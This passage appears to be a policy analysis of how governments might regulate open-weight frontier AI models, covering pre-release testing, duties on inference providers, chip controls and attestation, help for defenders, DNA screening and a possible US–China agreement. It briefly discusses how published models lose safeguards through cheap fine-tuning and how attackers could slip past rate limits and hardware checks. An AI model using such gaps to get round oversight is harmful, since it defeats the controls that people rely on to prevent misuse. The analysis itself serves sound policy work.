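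Dario Amodei wants Congress to make testing compulsory. In a July statement published by Anthropic, he supported testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks (the last being the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He also supported exempting weaker models from start-ups and universities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators are outside experts with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed that leading developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator.

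Most of this happens before release, so it suits open-weight developers. The limit on self-improvement is harder to combine with publication. Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the company published the weights during that time, other laboratories could immediately use the model in their own research, so a law would have to delay publication too.

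Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, but that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic would gain commercially from a rule that slowed its open rivals, so where a law sets the threshold deserves careful scrutiny. That commercial interest is a weaker reason to reject testing, since Anthropic's own models would have to pass the same tests.

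### Duties on the companies that give access

Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If so, publishing a model removes the most obvious one, control over its weights. The remaining chokepoints are mostly companies that can refuse a customer. A chip maker can refuse a sale, a cloud company can refuse to rent its machines, and a closed developer can close an account that a rival is using for distillation. Safety duties can also apply to some of these companies after a model is public, because many people who use a very large model never run it themselves.

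A website such as Hugging Face can record which account downloaded a model, but not what the user did with it. An inference provider, which runs the model for paying customers, receives all their requests and can filter them. A cloud company that rents out bare chips knows who pays and how many chips they use, but usually not which model they run.

The inference provider is therefore the best party to regulate. It can restore the safeguards that the developer lost by publishing the weights, by checking customers' identities, keeping records for a limited time and filtering dangerous requests. Under such a rule, anyone could still download the weights without giving a name. Just Security's warning that identity checks would end open access concerns controls on the models themselves. Regulating how companies serve their customers should also raise fewer free speech problems than requiring a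 licence to publish.

For now, these duties have some force because the best open models are so large that most criminal groups would have to rent chips to run them. Renting the 32 chips that K3 needs costs about $1,536 a day, which a criminal group could afford. The rental would not stand out, though, because ordinary businesses place orders of that size. A training run on ten thousand chips would cost about $480,000 a day at the same price and would be much easier to notice. The Commerce Department once proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs, but the rule never took effect, and it would not have covered people who only run a finished model.

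Rate limits have a similar weakness. AISI estimates that one attempted network attack costs $46, so an attacker could try ten companies for $460, which looks like normal use. Attacking a thousand companies would cost about $46,000 and leave a pattern that a provider might recognise. Rate limits would therefore do more against mass campaigns than against a careful attack on one hospital.

Government pressure on a provider can change how a model operates. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Officials could not have made that deal over copies on private machines. Anthropic's detection of the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 also supports targeting providers. But Anthropic was monitoring its own model and had a reputation to protect, while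 a small firm that resells K3 has less reason to look for misuse.

MacCarthy thinks the main gap is offshore, where American law cannot easily reach data centres and their customers. Heavy duties in America could send more users offshore. The June suspension already damaged trust in American services, according to Lawfare. Japan's Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models. Some users also choose open models to keep their data from a provider. A hospital could still run the model on its own machines, but a small clinic that has to rent machines might not be able to.

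In the summer, the White House reportedly considered an order that would have made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would be a poor version of this response because it would select models by nationality, covering a weak Chinese translation model but not a strong American hacking model. Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed the July letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them profit from open models, but a duty that applied only to models that reached a set level of ability in tests would answer much of their objection.

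### Controls on chips, and checks built into them

Chip controls do nothing about a model that is already public, but they can slow the training of the next one. In the July statement, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Chip controls might also affect such a model, while rules on releasing weights would not.

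Controls on chips and chipmaking machines work if the United States and the other countries that make them all restrict their sale. The gaps include smuggling, computing rented abroad and China's own production. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, are not yet ready for production. Chiu argues that American and allied companies speed up Chinese progress by continuing to service equipment, and that existing US rules allow a response. If so, Washington could tighten the controls without new legislation.

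The evidence on how much the controls achieve is mixed. Just Security argues that they buy time and preserve leverage over critical supply chains, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. With the controls in place, Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months. This gap doesn't show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how large it would be without them.

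A chip's seller also loses control over what the buyer does with it. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites Dean Ball's worry that American-subsidised data centres abroad could end up running Chinese models. Checks built into the hardware might restore some control. Gomes recommends attestation and FlexHEG, a proposed design for chips that can enforce agreed rules on their own use. In attestation, a chip holds a secret key that is hard to extract. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the key to sign that number along with a statement about itself, such as its identity and the software it is running. The inspector can then check the signature.

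The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signed reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Lisbon, for example, a reply that fast shows that the chip is not in China. A slow reply shows much less, because the network may have been busy.

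Checking what a chip computes is far harder. Gomes suggests recording training runs and limiting the computing power available for unattested work, to stop anyone from secretly using a large cluster to strip a model's safeguards. But that kind of fine-tuning can take only a few examples and very little computing, far below any limit that wouldn't also restrict ordinary customers. Running a modified model is also hard to distinguish from running the original at the chip level. Hardware checks are therefore better suited to detecting smuggled chips and secret training runs than to policing how people use K3.

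They would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A chip that reports its workload could show a government what a newspaper or an opposition party is working on, and a chip that needs permission to run at full speed gives someone the power to refuse it. Foreign buyers saw Fable 5 disappear overnight, so they might reasonably expect Washington to use such a power in a trade dispute, and they might turn to Huawei. A location check that sends only the chip's identity and a signed number is much less objectionable. Gomes also acknowledges the problem of older hardware, since millions of chips already in use lack these features and attackers would choose those.

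### Using the delay

Chip controls and closed models both give defenders time, which helps only if they act. Here the June order's defensive measures are more useful than its review of models. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the security agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which fixes to distribute first. The order also directed officials to make defensive tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

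Repairing software flaws protects people whichever AI model attackers use, and it does not require foreign governments to cooperate. The main obstacle is that owners of old equipment often cannot install updates quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski think that AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so finding more is not enough.

In the earlier calculation, 79% of the slowly updated machines were still exposed when an open model arrived after 90 days. Delaying the model by another 30 days would reduce this to 71%. Doubling the speed of updates, so that half of the remaining machines install the repair every 90 days instead of every 180, would reduce it to 63% without delaying the model further. Funding engineers at water companies could therefore reduce exposure more than an extra month of restrictions on the model.

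Defenders also need access to strong models that will do defensive work, which Hugging Face lacked in July. Under the executive order, developers can work with the government to choose trusted partners who receive a model early. Axios reported that it was unclear in August who these partners would be or whether any foreign governments would qualify. If the list consists mainly of large American companies, the defenders with the fewest resources will benefit least from the delay.

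A clearinghouse can also make it harder for attackers to exploit flaws revealed by published repairs, by having suppliers prepare updates together and release them at the same time. It cannot prevent this entirely, because some customers will always install updates late.

Biology needs a different kind of defence because anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many already do this voluntarily. The check is little burden on honest laboratories, and it works whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook. Hong's trial, in which novices struggled with laboratory work, suggests that controls on physical steps remain useful.

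Screening fails if a supplier doesn't check, if a customer splits an order between several companies, or if someone alters a sequence enough to avoid a match. Buyers may also avoid it by using small machines to make DNA in their own laboratories. A legal duty on every supplier and machine maker would close some of these gaps, but it would need to apply in every country with a DNA industry. Amodei also fears that future models might help people weaponise viruses with widely available materials, in which case screening would catch fewer attempts. Even so, weak screening is more useful than delaying a model's release by another few months, which is too short a time to develop a vaccine.

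### Supplying tested open models

Governments could also try to replace Chinese open models with better-tested ones, which would require a good alternative but no ban. The best American candidate so far, Amazon's Ergo, is nearly three months further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. Many customers will therefore keep choosing the Chinese model.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a "safe harbor" for American ones. A safe harbor protects companies from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. It would improve safety only if those conditions were demanding, such as a requirement to publish the results of hostile fine-tuning by an outside tester. Without such conditions, it would just reduce the legal risk of releasing a dangerous model.

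Releasing more open models spreads the technology further, but how much this matters depends on how each new model compares with what people can already download. Ergo is weaker overall than K3.1 Pro, so it probably gives attackers little that they lacked, though a weaker model can still be stronger at one dangerous task. An American model that overtook the Chinese ones would attract more customers but also give attackers a new tool. A sensible rule would let developers match, but not exceed, the best available open model on hacking and biology, and compete on everything else, such as languages, reliability and cost. Moonshot tried something like this when it filtered hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training.

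Even a successful American or European open model would leave the Chinese models online for criminals to use. It would give ordinary users a model with less risk of hidden faults and a supplier they can hold responsible. It would also reduce the influence that Beijing gains when other countries build their services on Chinese models. These are good reasons to support such alternatives, but they are mostly separate from misuse.

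Some customers need a cheap, dependable service more than a copy of the model. Gomes expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users in places where auditing is possible. Ball has similarly suggested that American developers run their models in data centres abroad with government support. Such a service can keep its safeguards in place, unlike an open model. But after June 2026, foreign governments will want a binding promise that Washington will not switch it off.

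### Agreement between the United States and China

Neither American testing nor Chinese licensing can stop a release in the other country, so only an agreement would cover both. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other and officials needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel does not limit what either country's developers publish.

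Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement contained this. None of these accounts describes a limit on releasing model weights.

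The American and Chinese governments still have some common ground. Both fear attacks on their infrastructure by groups they do not control, and Amodei thinks that limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already work together against online fraud and networks that distribute child sexual abuse material. He argues that Washington would have more leverage if it required every model sold in the United States, open or closed, to follow the same safety rules. It currently sets no requirements for Chinese open models, so it has nothing to offer in return for better behaviour.

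China's draft catalogue, the rescinded American category for closed weights and California's SB 53 also share a threshold of 10^26 training operations. It would be a convenient starting point for a treaty, since large training runs are hard to hide. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^26. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, enough to show up in a region's electricity demand.

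But a limit at 10^26 operations would probably miss the models that matter. K3's training took an estimated 10^25 or so, about a tenth of the limit, and better methods will keep lowering the number needed. Governments would also have to inspect data centres to count the operations, and neither country is likely to allow that where it also trains military systems.

A limit based on what a model can do at release would be easier to check than it first appears. Inspectors would not have to search for secret models, because publishing the weights is the very act that the agreement would govern, and everyone can see it. After publication either side can download the file and test it. Before publication, the two governments would need:

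- a short list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a defended network without help
- tests that both accept and that developers have not trained on
- a fixed period in which outsiders can test a hosted model before the weights come out
- an agreed result that stops the release

The shared tests are the hardest part. The American benchmarks are classified, and the National Security Agency will not want to show Chinese officials which attacks it considers most dangerous. Chinese officials would not block a Chinese company on the basis of a secret American test. A third country's institute could run the tests instead, or each government could test its own models and check the other's published weights. Under the second arrangement, a government would discover a breach too late to recall the weights, but the cheating would become public, and that government could end its own restraint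 in response.

The waiting period is more realistic, since Chinese developers already do something similar. K3, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 each had a gap of about two weeks or less between the first announcement and the promised release of the weights. A government could require a 30-day wait. A developer might cheat by giving testers a weaker model than the one it later publishes, but testers could repeat a sample of their questions on the published weights and compare the answers.

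Gomes goes further and proposes an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison is limited because uranium is hard to make and can be weighed, whereas anyone can copy a model file. An agreement would also hurt countries on neither side, because many of them rely on open weights for their own services. Two governments would decide which models the rest of the world may have, and they might be tempted to cite safety as a reason to keep the best ones at home.

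### What is feasible, and for how long

The table ranks the responses by how likely it is that governments could put them in place and that doing so would reduce harm, with 1 as the most feasible. The ranking is a judgement, and the differences between adjacent ranks are small.

| Response | Now | After another year of smaller, cheaper models | Without Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for defenders during the delay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
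| Controls on chips and remote computing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Duties on hosts, clouds and inference providers | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Testing before release | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested open alternatives | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| US–China rule on releases | 6 | 6 | Impossible |

Help for defenders ranks first in every case because it works no matter who published the model or how small it is. Chip controls are already in force and have never needed Beijing's consent. They remain near the top after a year because training the best models should still take large clusters, although each model will need fewer chips.

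Duties on providers lose the most effectiveness. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures showing that the price of a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that now costs about $560,000 a year to run would cost about $62,000 a year later. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for three or four chips, which would fit in one server that a criminal group could own. The figures are prices for paid services, so the cost of running a model on one's own hardware may not fall at exactly the same rate, but the direction is clear. The duties would keep some value because providers would still see ordinary customers and careless criminals.

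Testing before release ranks higher after a year because it does not depend on a model's size. If China does not take part, testing would cover only American and European open models. These usually trail the Chinese ones, so a dangerous ability would normally become public in a Chinese model before testing could prevent its release. Tested alternatives would then become somewhat more attractive, since users would know even less about the Chinese models they download.

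An agreement with China is the least feasible response but the only one that could keep the strongest open models from the public. It also gets harder to design over time, because more governments would have to join as training becomes cheaper.
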